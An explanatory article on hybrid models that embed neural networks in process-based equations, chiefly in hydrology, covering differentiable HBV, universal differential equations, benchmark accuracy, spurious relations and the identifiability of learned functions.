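# Learning unknown processes from data instead of assuming their form, and the risk of spurious relations

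## What is gained and what is risked when data replace an assumed process?

A scientific model of a river, a chemical reactor or the climate is a set of equations, one for every process that the modeller thinks important. Some of these equations are well established, such as the conservation of mass. Others describe processes that nobody understands well at the scale of the model, so the modeller assumes a plausible formula and adjusts its constants until the results agree with measurements. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried replacing the doubtful formula with a flexible function, usually a neural network, fitted to data. The fitted function can predict better than the formula did, and its shape may point to a relation that nobody had written down. But it can also fit the data very well and still be wrong. Hydrology, the study of water on land, illustrates both the gain and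 the risk well, because the water balance is simple to write down but the way a landscape releases water is complicated.

### One bucket and one missing equation

A catchment is the area of land that drains to a given point on a river. The simplest model treats it as a single bucket. Rain fills it, evaporation and the river empty it, and the stored water changes by the difference:

dS/dt = P − E − Q

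Here S is storage, P rain, E evaporation and Q the outflow to the river. The equation expresses conservation of mass but doesn't specify how fast the bucket drains, so the modeller has to decide how Q depends on S. Soil physics is of limited help. Adamovic, Braud and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the simple dynamical systems approach in a Mediterranean context*, point out that the standard flow equations suit a point in the soil. Modellers who apply them to a whole catchment have to tune "effective" parameters, which are sometimes hard to link to anything measurable.

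Modellers usually assume a form for the process. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Modeling rainfall-runoff* relates stored water S to outflow Q by S = kQⁿ. With n = 1, the constant k is a time, roughly how long water stays in the store, and the modeller estimates it from past storms. In the chapter's example of a two-hour storm, the river peaks at 17 mm per hour when k is half an hour. When k is two hours, the peak is 9.1 mm per hour and comes half an hour later. But once the rain stops, the formula makes the flow decay exponentially whatever the value of k, so no value can reproduce a river that falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

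A process has an unknown form when the formula itself is in question, not just the parameters, which are numbers inside a chosen formula. The choice of form has large effects. *Nonlinear storage-discharge relations and catchment streamflow regimes* (2009) derived the river flow statistics implied by three assumed forms: a concave power law, a convex power law and a hyperbola. Depending on how nonlinear the relation is, the distribution of flows is bell-shaped, steadily decreasing or two-peaked.

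Kirchner (2008), in *Are hydrologic systems complex, or just complicated*, proposed to estimate the form from the river instead. The trick is to look at times when rain and evaporation are close to zero. The balance then shrinks to dS/dt ≈ −Q, and the sensitivity of outflow to storage follows from the flow record alone:

dQ/dS ≈ −(dQ/dt) / Q

The method does not require storage measurements. Adamovic and colleagues applied it to four sub-catchments of the Ardèche in southern France, using hourly data from rainless winter nights over nine years. Under the textbook formula S = kQⁿ, the sensitivity of flow to storage must be a straight line when plotted against flow on logarithmic axes. They found a curve that bends downward. No choice of k and n produces that curve, so learning the form from the data corrected an error that fitting the parameters could not.

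Even so, the fitted model assumed that outflow depends only on storage. It worked well in wet periods and poorly in summer, when evaporation is high and measurements of low flow are inaccurate. Beven (2026) argues for treating small catchments as hysteretic, meaning that the same storage can occur with different outflows depending on whether the land is wetting up or drying out. If that is right, a single curve of outflow against storage cannot describe them, however freely it is fitted.

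### What a network adds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Hybrid modelling of a sugar boiling process* (2012) describes training as an algorithm adjusting the weights to make the squared error between the network's outputs and the desired outputs as small as possible. A network trained to predict river flow from storage, for example, might learn a straight line, a curve, or a line with a kink at the point where the soil overflows, without the modeller choosing the shape in advance.

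Shen, Appling and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences*, base their case on the freedom to learn a process from data instead of assuming its form. They compare networks with process-based models, whose equations people write from what they know or assume about each process. The builder of a process-based model must specify every process in it, "even if they are only assumptions". With a network, data can make up for uncertain processes, and the fit may reveal unrecognised connections. In their notation, a modeller doing traditional calibration looks for a parameter θ within a given function g ("θ = ?"), while a network lets the modeller look for g itself ("g = ?").

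Shen and colleagues argue that improving the assumed equations is very slow. When a model disagrees with observations, its developers first recalibrate the parameters. If that fails, they guess at a cause, rewrite part of the structure, test the new version against the data, and repeat. The work is expensive and depends on the developers' intuition and the code they inherited, so years or decades can pass before anyone changes how a model represents a given process. It is harder still because vegetation, farming and water management all affect the water cycle, and few people know all of them well. Older calibration methods can also hardly handle more than a few dozen parameters, while gradient-based training can fit the around 500,000 weights of the neural networks common in hydrology.

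Shen and colleagues also credit process-based models with advantages that a pure network lacks. Such models respect physical laws, and they compute intermediate quantities, so a hydrologist can report that a river flooded because the soil was saturated. A network trained only on river flow predicts only river flow. It also needs a lot of data and inherits whatever errors and biases the data contain. Shen and colleagues are advocating a combination of the two kinds of model, but their list of drawbacks is fair.

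The evidence on how much assumed equations have missed comes mostly from one kind of network and one score. The network is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a network for time series. It carries a set of internal numbers from one day to the next and updates them with each day's weather, so snow that falls in January can still raise the predicted flow in April. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) notes that this suits hydrology especially well, since a catchment also has states that evolve through time.

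The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect prediction has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. If the flows on three days are 1, 2 and 6, their mean is 3 and their squared distances from it add up to 14. A model that predicts 2, 2 and 5 has squared errors adding up to 2, so its NSE is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Because the errors are squared, high flows dominate the score, and a model can score well while predicting dry-season flows badly.

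*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) reports in its survey of the field that LSTMs have beaten process-based models by a wide margin on samples of hundreds of catchments. The LSTMs needed only daily weather and a handful of fixed catchment attributes. The process-based models had the same inputs, so their equations failed to extract information that the inputs contained.

Equations may also be able to extract the information that a network finds in the data. Xia started from a simple storage model and refined it with the help of AI agents, each time tracing a visible error to a hypothesis from the literature. The resulting model has 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculations. Its median NSE in years kept out of the fitting is 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States, against 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM. On 505 drier Australian catchments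 that played no part in its development, it scores 0.778 and the LSTM 0.762. Averages of three LSTMs still score slightly higher than the averaged version of Xia's model. Xia used the networks to measure how much information the inputs held, then looked for equations that could perform as well. Using networks this way is more modest than replacing the equations with them, and perhaps more useful for science.

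### From fully prescribed to fully learned

Most of the interesting models lie somewhere between a page of equations and a bare network. A hybrid model joins prescribed equations and a learned component, a flexible function fitted to data, and runs them as one. The bucket shows how far the learning can go (NN stands for a neural network):

| Kind of model | Outflow from the bucket | What the data supply |
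|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Q = (S/k)^(1/n) | the numbers k and n |
| Hybrid, learned parameter | the same formula, with k = NN(soil, slope, …) | a rule linking k to the land |
| Hybrid, learned process | Q = NN(S), inside dS/dt = P − E − Q | the outflow function |
| Fully learned | Q = NN(past weather), with no bucket | everything |

*Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) writes hybrid and fully learned models as cases of one general equation with switches. When the known mechanism is switched on, the network corrects or completes it, in what is often called a universal differential equation. Otherwise, the network alone gives the rate of change. There are other ways to include physics, and Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, sorts them into four families. One of these leaves the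 network's structure free but penalises the network during training for breaking a known law.

*Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) comes close to a bucket model with a learned process. Its bucket is a single soil store that conserves water, and a neural architecture represents the flows. The paper lists as a limitation that one store does not explicitly represent several processes that can influence runoff. Using a single store is also an assumption, and making the flows flexible does not remove it.

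Chemical engineers were building such models more than thirty years ago. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow while an operator adds nutrients. The bookkeeping resembles that of the bucket. *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025) gives it for a reactor of this type:

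dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

X is the concentration of cells, F the rate of feeding and V the volume, so the cells multiply at a rate μ while the feed dilutes them. The dilution term is certain, but the growth rate μ depends on the biology of the cells, and Psichogios and Ungar used a network to estimate such quantities. Their hybrid model interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a network on its own and needed far fewer training examples.

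*From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports that established estimation techniques did better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available, but the hybrid did better when that model was incomplete or unreliable. The data were also synthetic, which made the test conditions favorable. Schubert and coauthors soon tried the idea on a real baker's yeast process. They added rules to decide when the network's output was reliable, since it might be used under conditions unlike those in its training data. Agharafeie and colleagues found that publications on bioprocess hybrids peaked at 15 papers in 2004, declined until about 2015, and have surged since.

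Control engineers used the term "grey-box" for models between the white box of known equations and the black box of pure data. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) treats this as a broader term than "hybrid" and uses a small example to show the value of partial knowledge. If a response depends on three factors, a neural network alone needs experiments that vary all three, at least eight if each takes a high and a low value. If theory already gives the effect of one factor, four experiments are enough, and the model can predict at untested values of that factor as long as the mechanism holds. However, any error in the supposed knowledge biases the whole model. Modellers can reduce this risk by prescribing less, but the model then relies more heavily on the data.

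### How a good fit can mislead

Modellers normally test a fit on years they kept out of training. This test exposes a network that has merely memorised its data, but it can miss other faults.

Several functions may fit the data about equally well. Nobody measures the water in the bucket, and evaporation is usually estimated. If a model overestimates summer evaporation, a learned outflow function can compensate by releasing less water, so the simulated river flow is right even though both terms are wrong. Hydrologists call this equifinality, and they knew it from ordinary calibration long before they used neural networks. A more flexible function allows more of these compensating errors.

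The relation a network learns may not be causal. Shen and colleagues warn that data always contain confounding factors, so a network can produce the right results for the wrong reasons. A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the output, so that the two correlate without one causing the other. In a region where farmers cleared the flat land and left the steep land under forest, forest cover and sudden floods will go together because steep land also sheds rain quickly. Slope is the confounder. A network may accurately predict how fast a river rises from forest cover, even in catchments outside its training data. This relation is spurious because it holds in the data but does not show what would happen if someone felled the trees. That hardly matters for next week's flood forecast, but for a decision about logging it matters more than the NSE does. A calibrated equation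 in a process-based model can also reproduce a river's behaviour without describing it realistically, but the equation can at least be inspected.

Conditions may also move outside the training range, which is the region of conditions that the fitting data cover. If storage stayed between 50 and 200 mm throughout the record, nothing in the fit constrains what a network will output at 300 mm. A formula might fail there too, but it has some reason to hold if it describes the right mechanism. Shen and colleagues expect climate change to push many systems outside the observed range. They add that LSTMs have scored well in some long-term tests but lose much of their accuracy when the processes themselves are changing.

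## How is an unknown process learned inside a partly known model, and does it predict better?

A modeller putting a neural network inside a process-based model must first choose whether it will replace a number, a block of the calculation or a term in a differential equation. Shen and colleagues write all three options in one notation, where y is the model's output, u is its state (such as the water in each store), x is the weather and A is the set of fixed attributes of a site.

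### Three places for a network

The network can supply the parameters:

y = g(u, x, θ), with θ = NN(A)

The equation g stays as people wrote it. In a bucket model with outflow Q = kS, for example, k is now the fraction of the stored water that leaves each day. One network supplies k for every catchment in the data set, so training has to find a rule that links the land to k, and the same rule gives a k for a river that has no gauge. The linear form of the outflow is still an assumption, but it becomes a much weaker one if the network also takes the weather as input and resets k every day, which makes k a dynamic parameter. Q = kS can then produce any flow that the bucket has water for.

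The network can also replace a module:

y = g(g₁, g₂, NN(u, x, θ))

Here g₁ and g₂ are modules that the modeller trusts and keeps. HBV, a widely used bucket-type model named after the water-balance section of a Swedish hydrological bureau, has a module that decides how much rain and meltwater goes on to produce runoff:

effective rainfall = (rain + melt) × min((S/F)^β, 1)

S is the water in the soil, F is the amount the soil can hold and β is a shape parameter. When the soil is half full, a quarter of the rain flows on if β is 2, and half of it if β is 1. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt HBV so that a network could replace this formula. The network takes the same quantities as input and calculates how much water flows on. The model then subtracts that amount from the water in the soil, so the water balance still holds.

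The third place is inside a governing equation:

du/dt = g(g₁, g₂, NN(u, x, θ))

For the bucket this gives dS/dt = P − E − NN(S). This differs from replacing a module mainly in how time is treated. Feng and colleagues point out that a network in a daily model learns a process's total effect over a day, which depends on the length of the time step. A network in a differential equation learns the rate at each instant, which a numerical solver must then integrate over time.

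An equation of this third kind is a universal differential equation. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, define it as a differential equation that contains at least one universal function approximator, meaning a function that can come as close as one likes to any other if it has enough parameters. One of their reaction models describes a substance X that stimulates its own production:

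dX/dt = v Xⁿ/(Xⁿ + Kⁿ) − dX

The first term models production with a Hill function, an S-shaped curve that comes from work on how molecules bind to receptors. The last term is decay at a rate d. Biologists often use the Hill function because it is convenient and plausible, without knowing that production follows it. A modeller can replace it with a neural network U(X) and keep the decay term. Loman and Baker use networks with at most 12 hidden units and prevent negative outputs, since a production rate can't be negative.

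Two other methods have similar names. In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), the network supplies the entire right-hand side, so the bucket becomes dS/dt = NN(S, P, E) and nothing stops water from appearing or vanishing. People use the term loosely, though. Xia applies it to models in which networks replace only the fluxes between stores. In a physics-informed neural network, the network represents the solution S(t) itself, and the equation enters as a penalty. If someone had measured storage, training would minimise

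Σ(S_NN − S_observed)² + λ Σ(dS_NN/dt − P + E + Q)²

The second sum measures how badly the fitted curve violates the water balance, and λ sets how heavily a violation is penalized. Loman and Baker call this a soft constraint. The curve can lose a little water where that brings it closer to the data, whereas in a universal differential equation the solver enforces the balance. Bradley, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the integration between first-principles and data-driven modeling*, consider "physics-informed machine learning" to be in many ways a synonym for hybrid modelling, so the equations are a safer guide than the label to which method a study used.

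A modeller can also place the network after the process-based model to correct its output. Feng and colleagues deliberately avoided this. They cite work by Jiang and coauthors on 591 US catchments, where the median NSE was 0.48 without such a corrector and 0.71 with it. It's hard to say what the process-based model's equations contributed to the 0.71.

### Training through the solver

Nobody can show the network examples of the correct k, because nobody has measured it. Training works backwards from the river instead. The modeller runs the whole model with the current weights, compares the simulated flow with the observed flow, computes how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Then the cycle starts again. Bradley and colleagues give the update as

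w_new = w − η ∇f(w)

where f is the error, ∇f its gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each weight) and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 mm of water, 2 mm of rain falls on the first day, nothing evaporates, and the current guess for k is 0.3. On the first day 0.3 × 10 = 3 mm flows out, which leaves 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 mm. On the second day 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 mm flows out. The gauge recorded 2 mm on the second day, so the error is 0.7 mm and the squared error is 0.49.

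The gradient has to account for two effects of k. A larger k drains more of the 9 mm on the second day, but it also means that less than 9 mm is left by then. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, follows both routes from the error back to k:

- The squared error changes by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for each unit of second-day outflow.
- The direct route multiplies this by the storage of 9 mm, which gives 12.6.
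- The route through storage multiplies it by 0.3 (the effect of storage on outflow) and by −10 (the effect of k on the water left after the first day), which gives −4.2.

The sum is 8.4. With a learning rate of 0.01, k moves from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.084 = 0.216. Running the model again with this k gives a second-day outflow of about 2.13 mm, much closer to the observed 2 mm. If a network had supplied k, the calculation would also multiply 8.4 by the derivative of k with respect to each weight.

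More steps take k to 0.2, which fits the observation exactly. Starting at 0.9 instead leads to k = 1, which also fits exactly but means that the bucket empties completely every day. A gauge reading from the first day would separate the two, since the bucket releases 2 mm that day if k = 0.2 and 10 mm if k = 1. Nobody observed the process itself, which is how outflow depends on storage, or the storage on the second day. Loman and Baker have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A fit can settle on a poor solution near its starting point, so they run each fit from between 100 and 400 different starting points.

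Real models have many stores and simulate thousands of days, so nobody derives their gradients by hand. Most hybrid models in hydrology use automatic differentiation, in which software such as PyTorch records every arithmetic operation and applies the chain rule to them in reverse. According to Shen and colleagues, it works even with thresholds, such as a soil that overflows only above its capacity, because the calculation is smooth on either side. Adjoint methods, an older alternative, require the modeller to derive a second set of equations for each new problem and solve them to get the gradient. A cruder method, changing one weight slightly at a time and rerunning the model, would take 10,001 runs for a single update of 10,000 weights. To use automatic differentiation, someone has to rewrite the old model on a platform that supports it, sometimes with changes to its mathematics.

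For each update, Feng and colleagues calculated the error over 100 one-year stretches of record drawn from many rivers, running the model on a year of earlier weather before each stretch to fill its water stores. They gave a weight of 0.75 to the ordinary error and 0.25 to the error after a logarithmic transformation, which makes dry-season flow count for more. River flow was the only target. They call this end-to-end training and argue that it also avoids the errors that come from estimating the parameters in a separate step first.

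Shen and colleagues describe how Bindas and coauthors modeled water moving down a river network. The roughness of the channels, which slows the water, was unknown, so a neural network learned it from the flow at one downstream gauge, without any roughness measurements. The learned roughness followed something like a power law in catchment area, as hydrologists expected.

### Accuracy on rivers with gauges

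The differentiable version of HBV is the best-known test of the method. In a 2022 study, Feng and colleagues trained it on data from 671 US catchments for 1980 to 1995 and tested it on the same catchments for 1995 to 2010. An LSTM estimated HBV's parameters from the weather and 35 attributes of each catchment. The median NSE was 0.732 with one set of weather data and 0.715 with another, compared with 0.748 and 0.722 for an LSTM that predicted flow directly. Earlier process-based models with parameters from a general rule had reached only about 0.53.

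On the second set of weather data, unmodified HBV with network-supplied parameters scored 0.628. The modified HBV scored 0.694 with fixed parameters and 0.715 when two of them could change daily. Those two were β, from the runoff formula, and a new exponent that controls how evaporation falls as the soil dries. None of these scores comes from the version in which a network replaces the runoff formula, so they are mainly evidence for learning parameters, though the daily changes let the modeled processes vary somewhat over time.

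The largest jump, from 0.628 to 0.694, seems to come mostly from averaging the outputs of sixteen copies of HBV, each with its own parameters. The copies are meant to represent patches of land that respond differently. Xia attributes most of the modified model's gain over plain HBV to this mixture and cites a 2026 study by Poudel and Steinschneider, in which sixteen copies with fixed parameters score 0.71 and one copy scores 0.63. The mixture arguably learns the form of a process, since sixteen buckets that overflow at different levels together produce a smooth curve that no single bucket has. But it doesn't use a network to discover an unknown process, and sixteen sets of parameters are harder to interpret than one.

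The daily parameters suggest that HBV is missing something. In the learned values, β starts high in October, falls to its lowest in March or April and rises again from May or June, so the same soil moisture yields more runoff in early spring than in autumn. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network may have supplied a link that HBV lacks, between deep groundwater and how quickly rain runs off. They also suggest that the pattern could arise because leafy vegetation holds back more water in the warm season. They warn against making many parameters dynamic, because the model could then effectively become an LSTM. To test whether the equations still constrain such a model, other researchers have deliberately given it implausible structures.

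Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, built an hourly successor to the 2022 model that covers more than 800,000 river reaches in the United States. Xia, who was not part of the Pennsylvania State University group that developed differentiable HBV, re-implemented the daily version and compared it with other models on the test years 2011 to 2019. The median NSEs were as follows:

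| Test | Differentiable HBV | LSTM | Process-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, hourly, 2,831 US gauges | 0.683 | 0.359 | 0.461 (National Water Model) |
| Yang and colleagues, hourly, smaller US benchmark catchments | 0.710 | 0.726 and 0.716 | 0.545 (National Water Model) |
| Xia, daily, United States | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.690 (HBV) |
| Xia, daily, Britain | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.825 (HBV) |

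The hybrid has a large lead over the National Water Model, the US government's operational system. The 0.359 score is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because it comes from one operational LSTM system that also does badly on the benchmark catchments. Two research LSTMs score slightly higher than the hybrid on those catchments. The hybrid's median error there is smaller in high flows, at 13.4 per cent against 16.8 and 15.4 for the LSTMs, but larger in low flows, at 51.4 per cent against 37.6 for the better-scoring LSTM. The comparison isn't quite even, because the hybrid and the LSTMs used different weather data. Yang and colleagues also report smaller errors for very rare floods, which is relevant to how such models behave outside the training range.

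One experiment supports the use of existing process knowledge. Adding an equation for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it barely changed the median NSE, from 0.706 to 0.710, but reduced the errors in flood peaks, most of all in small, dry catchments. A person had to suspect that this process was missing and write the equation. The hybrid model still predicts poorly in dry catchments, where its median NSE is 0.343, compared with 0.729 in humid ones.

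The hybrid compares less well with the other models in Xia's study than in the original 2022 study. It is 0.037 or 0.038 behind the LSTM, a wider gap than in 2022. Its lead over plain HBV is only 0.023 in the United States and 0.007 in Britain, compared with 0.087 in 2022. The two studies used different years and weather data, so only the gaps within each are worth comparing. Xia also used a stronger version of plain HBV, which calculated snow separately for five elevation bands.

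In Xia's comparison, a network estimates parameters from catchment attributes for both plain HBV and Xia's own refined model, which outperforms the hybrid in both countries. Learning the link between catchment attributes and parameters therefore has broad support. For rivers with long records, the case for using a network to replace the processes as well is weaker than it seemed in 2022.

### Accuracy on rivers without gauges

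Most rivers have no long record, and the equations might help more there. Feng and colleagues predicted this in 2022, reasoning that an LSTM without physical laws may not learn the true causal link between the land and the flow. Feng, Beck and colleagues tested the idea in two ways in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (2023). In the easier test, they split the US catchments at random into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, so most test catchments had training catchments nearby. In the harder test, they divided the country into seven regions and left one region out of training at a time.

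In the easier test, the hybrid performed nearly as well as the LSTM or better, depending on the weather data. In the harder test, it performed better. This fits the paper's explanation that the equations limit what the network can do. The network can affect groundwater flow only by changing that flow's parameters, and any parameter that raises evaporation over the long run must lower river flow.

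The hybrid also predicted ten-year trends in mean flow and high flow better than the LSTM in regions left out of training. When catchments were left out at random instead, the two were about equal on these trends, and the hybrid was worse on trends in low flow. Both models were trained and tested on the same decade, 1989 to 1999, in different places. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict trends in a region it wasn't trained on, but doesn't test whether it can predict river flow under a climate that nobody has recorded yet.

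*Deep dive into hydrologic simulations at global scale* (Feng, Beck and colleagues, 2024) presented the first global version a year later. It used 3,753 catchments and scored the models with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation with errors in the mean and variability. A perfect score is again 1. In catchments outside the training data, the hybrid had a median KGE of 0.64, against 0.46 for a traditional method of transferring parameters. When whole continents were treated as ungauged, the hybrid also did better than the LSTM. It did worse than the LSTM in polar and very dry regions and where people heavily manage the water. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the structure of HBV. Adjusting the parameters of other processes cannot easily make up for a process missing from the equations.

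*Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a much finer version of the global model. This version ran HBV on units with a median area of 37 square kilometres, passed the water down the river network, and was trained on 4,746 catchments. The median daily NSE was 0.63 over all test catchments and 0.53 in those without training data, while GloFAS, a widely used operational global model, scored about 0.26. The finer model still did slightly worse than the LSTM in catchments where both did poorly.

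Ji and colleagues' test on 61 large rivers, none of which were in the training data, is perhaps more impressive. For the 28 rivers with less human influence, they compared simulated and observed trends in the share of rainfall that reaches the river. The hybrid explained more than 40 per cent of the differences in trend between rivers, while established global models mostly explained less than 13 per cent. The equations in those models are not fundamentally different from HBV's, so they attribute the improvement to the parameters learned from thousands of smaller catchments. Large lakes, wetlands and reservoirs remain a weakness.

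Xia's comparison also partly tests this. On catchments held out of training, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.677 in the United States and 0.739 in Britain, while the LSTM's was 0.719 and 0.723. The typical difference on individual catchments was not clearly distinguishable from zero in either country. When Xia averaged three trained copies of each model, the LSTM did better in both countries. The held-out catchments were scattered among the training ones, so the result contradicts at most the easier of the 2023 tests. The evidence that the hybrid does better in whole regions without data comes from the group that developed it.

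### Quantities that nobody measured in training

Like any process-based model, a hybrid computes evaporation, soil moisture and groundwater flow to make its prediction. Feng and colleagues compared the evaporation in their 2022 model with an estimate from satellite data. The median correlation over time was 0.85 for the version with two dynamic parameters and 0.79 for unmodified HBV. In the 2023 tests, the simulated evaporation kept a good seasonal cycle even in regions without training data. The satellite estimate also comes from a model, and Feng and colleagues say it should not be treated as the truth.

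Feng and colleagues also checked baseflow, the slow part of a river's flow that comes mostly from groundwater. Across catchments, the simulated share of baseflow had a correlation of 0.75 with an index from the flow record, compared with 0.62 for unmodified HBV. This is limited support for the model because the index is calculated by filtering the same kind of data that trained it, and Feng and colleagues find the agreement unsurprising.

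Better predictions of river flow did not always come with better estimates of internal quantities. The modified structure raised the median NSE for river flow from 0.628 to 0.694, but the correlation for evaporation stayed at 0.79. Making β dynamic raised the NSE further, to 0.711, but lowered the correlation for baseflow from 0.73 to 0.69.

Researchers already draw conclusions from these quantities. Ji and colleagues report that the share of baseflow in rivers shifted widely around the world between 2001 and 2020, and that the share of rain lost to evaporation changed by as much as 20 per cent in some regions. They connect these changes to flood risk, water supply and the flow of fresh water into estuaries. The estuary inflows can be checked against gauges, and from 2001 to 2010 the simulated trends explained about 68 per cent of the variation in the observed trends. The split between baseflow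 and surface runoff cannot be checked this way, because a gauge records only their sum.

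## Can the data determine the unknown process at all?

A longer river record does not always show how a hybrid model should divide the flow among its processes. If two versions of a process would produce exactly the same record, no amount of that kind of data can show which version is right. Modellers can often check for this before collecting data, because it depends on the form of the equations and on which quantities they measure.

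### From parameters to functions

Identifiability theory began with parameters. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data, unlimited and free of noise, would leave only one possible value for it. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand narrow it down to a useful range. The structural question comes first because real data can't determine a parameter that perfect data of the same kind couldn't.

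Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, illustrate the structural question with two quantities that feed each other:

X₁′ = −a·X₁ + b·X₂

X₂′ = c·X₁ − d·X₂

A prime marks a rate of change over time, and a, b, c and d are unknown numbers. Suppose an experimenter can measure only X₁. Solving the first equation for X₂ and putting the result into the second removes the hidden quantity:

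X₁″ + (a + d)·X₁′ + (ad − bc)·X₁ = 0

Even perfect measurements of X₁ determine only the two coefficients in this equation. The coefficients are 0.8 and 0.1 if a = 0.5, d = 0.3 and bc = 0.05, but also if a and d are both 0.4 and bc = 0.06.

The same test works for functions. An unknown function is globally identifiable if it is the same in every set of unknown functions and parameters that would give the same measurements. It is locally identifiable if those sets may contain alternatives to it, but none arbitrarily close to it. The same distinction applies to parameters. If production follows X²/(X² + K²), the data determine K² but not the sign of K, so the modeller resolves the ambiguity by requiring K to be positive.

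Loman and Baker explain that the test has to concern the function and not the network's weights, because different weights can give exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output, so the weights are never unique even when the function is. Twelve hidden units in one layer can be ordered in about 479 million ways.

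### A free function absorbs the terms around it

Even the simplest hybrid model can leave the unknown process open. Take again the substance X that stimulates its own production, now with both the production rate f(X) and the decay rate d unknown:

dX/dt = f(X) − d·X

Suppose someone measures X perfectly at every moment. Pick any other decay rate d*, and change the production function to

f*(X) = f(X) + (d* − d)·X

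The new pair then gives

f*(X) − d*·X = f(X) + d*·X − d·X − d*·X = f(X) − d·X

Both pairs give the same rate of change at every X, so they produce the same curve from any starting point. Since d* could be any number, infinitely many pairs fit perfectly.

For example, let f(X) = 2X²/(1 + X²) and d = 0.5. At X = 2, production is 1.6 and decay is 1.0, so X grows at a rate of 0.6. Raising d to 0.8 and adding 0.3·X to the production function increases production to 2.2 and decay to 1.6, so X still grows at 0.6. Testing on held-out data can't expose the wrong model, because both models make the same predictions for every experiment that only records X. Their predictions differ once somebody intervenes, for example with a drug that doubles the decay rate. X would then fall at a rate of 0.4 under the first model and 1.0 under the second.

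Loman and colleagues prove the same result for any prescribed term in place of −d·X, as long as it contains an unknown parameter. A falling object with unknown gravity and an unknown drag law is one of their examples, since a network for the drag can absorb any error in gravity. Another is a model of soil moisture M and the water V held in plants:

M′ = f(M, V) + P − ℓ·M

V′ = g(M, V) − m·V

Here f and g are unknown functions, P is an unknown constant supply of water, and ℓ and m are unknown loss rates. Even perfect records of both M and V leave P, ℓ and m arbitrary. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the general danger that the network may account for all the variation in the data, leaving the scientific parameters arbitrary and the scientific model unused.

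In these models the data determine only the whole right-hand side, such as f(X) − d·X. If the data include every variable, a neural ODE, which has no prescribed terms, recovers the same right-hand side, because the measurements give each rate of change directly. Loman and colleagues conclude that the hybrid version of such a model contributes "no mechanistic knowledge at all". With scarce data the prescribed term may still steer the fit towards a sensible curve, but the fitted d does not measure the decay rate. Experiments are needed to show how often trained hybrids override their known part in this way.

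There are several ways out. If a separate experiment supplies d, then f(X) = dX/dt + d·X and nothing is left to absorb. The modeller can also restrict what the network takes as input. In an oscillator with position X and velocity V, let the acceleration be

V′ = f(X) − k·X − c·V

A network for f can absorb the stiffness k, because both terms depend on position, but not the damping c, because the network doesn't take velocity as an input.

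Knowing something about the shape of f can also help, as Loman and Baker show for the self-activating substance. In the example, the true production function levels off at 2, while the version with 0.3·X added rises without limit. If production has to level off, only d = 0.5 is possible. If production only has to avoid decreasing, d can be 0.5 or more. Requiring production to be non-negative at every X gives the same limit. But a fit constrains the network mainly where there are data. If X stayed between 1 and 2, this requirement would rule out only values of d below −0.3, which doesn't help because a decay rate can't be negative anyway.

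### The choice of measurement

Models with several variables are less predictable. Loman and colleagues analyse a loop in which two substances activate each other:

X₁′ = f(X₂) − c·X₁

X₂′ = X₁ − d·X₂

The function f and the decay rates c and d are unknown. Suppose an experimenter measures only X₂. The second equation gives X₁ = X₂′ + d·X₂, and therefore X₁′ = X₂″ + d·X₂′. Putting both into the first equation eliminates X₁:

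X₂″ = −(c + d)·X₂′ + f(X₂) − cd·X₂

With perfect data from many starting points, the same X₂ occurs with different values of X₂′. The data therefore determine the coefficient c + d separately from the remainder f(X₂) − cd·X₂, but they do not determine c, d or f. If c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, then c = 0.6 and d = 0.5 fit equally well, because the sum is the same and adding 0.06·X₂ to f offsets the change in the product. If both rates must be positive, their product for this sum lies between 0 and about 0.30. The wrong versions of f then differ from the true one only by a linear term with a modest slope, so any bend or threshold in f is still visible.

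Measuring X₁ instead changes the answer. The hidden X₂ now sits inside f, so eliminating it means inverting the function:

X₂ = f⁻¹(X₁′ + c·X₁)

The rate c is now inside a curved function, so a linear term can no longer make up for a wrong value of c. The proof shows that two different values of c can both fit the data only if f is a straight line. Perfect data on X₁ determine f, c and d if f is not a straight line and has no flat stretches, and d is not zero.

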